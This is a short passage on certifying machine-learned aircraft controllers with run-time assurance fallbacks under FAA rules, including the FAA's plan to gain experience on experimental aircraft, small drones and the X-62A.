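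Even a perfect fallback would meet only part of the certification requirements, because the FAA's rules require a system to perform its intended function as well as keep the effects of failures acceptable. Suppose a learned autopilot keeps steering towards closed airspace and the fallback turns it back each time. The aircraft stays safe but eventually has to divert because it is low on fuel, so the autopilot has not done its job. The manufacturer would therefore still need evidence about the learned controller itself to certify it. The requirements for that evidence could be less strict than for a controller without a fallback, since a failure would lead to a diversion instead of a crash.

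The FAA proposes to gain experience at lower risk, using experimental aircraft, small drones and functions whose failure would have only minor effects. Run-time assurance suits this plan because engineers can record how often the fallback intervenes and whether the real aircraft stays within the model's predictions. The X-62A already offers such an opportunity, and its safety pilots provide further protection if both the learned controller and its software fallback fail.
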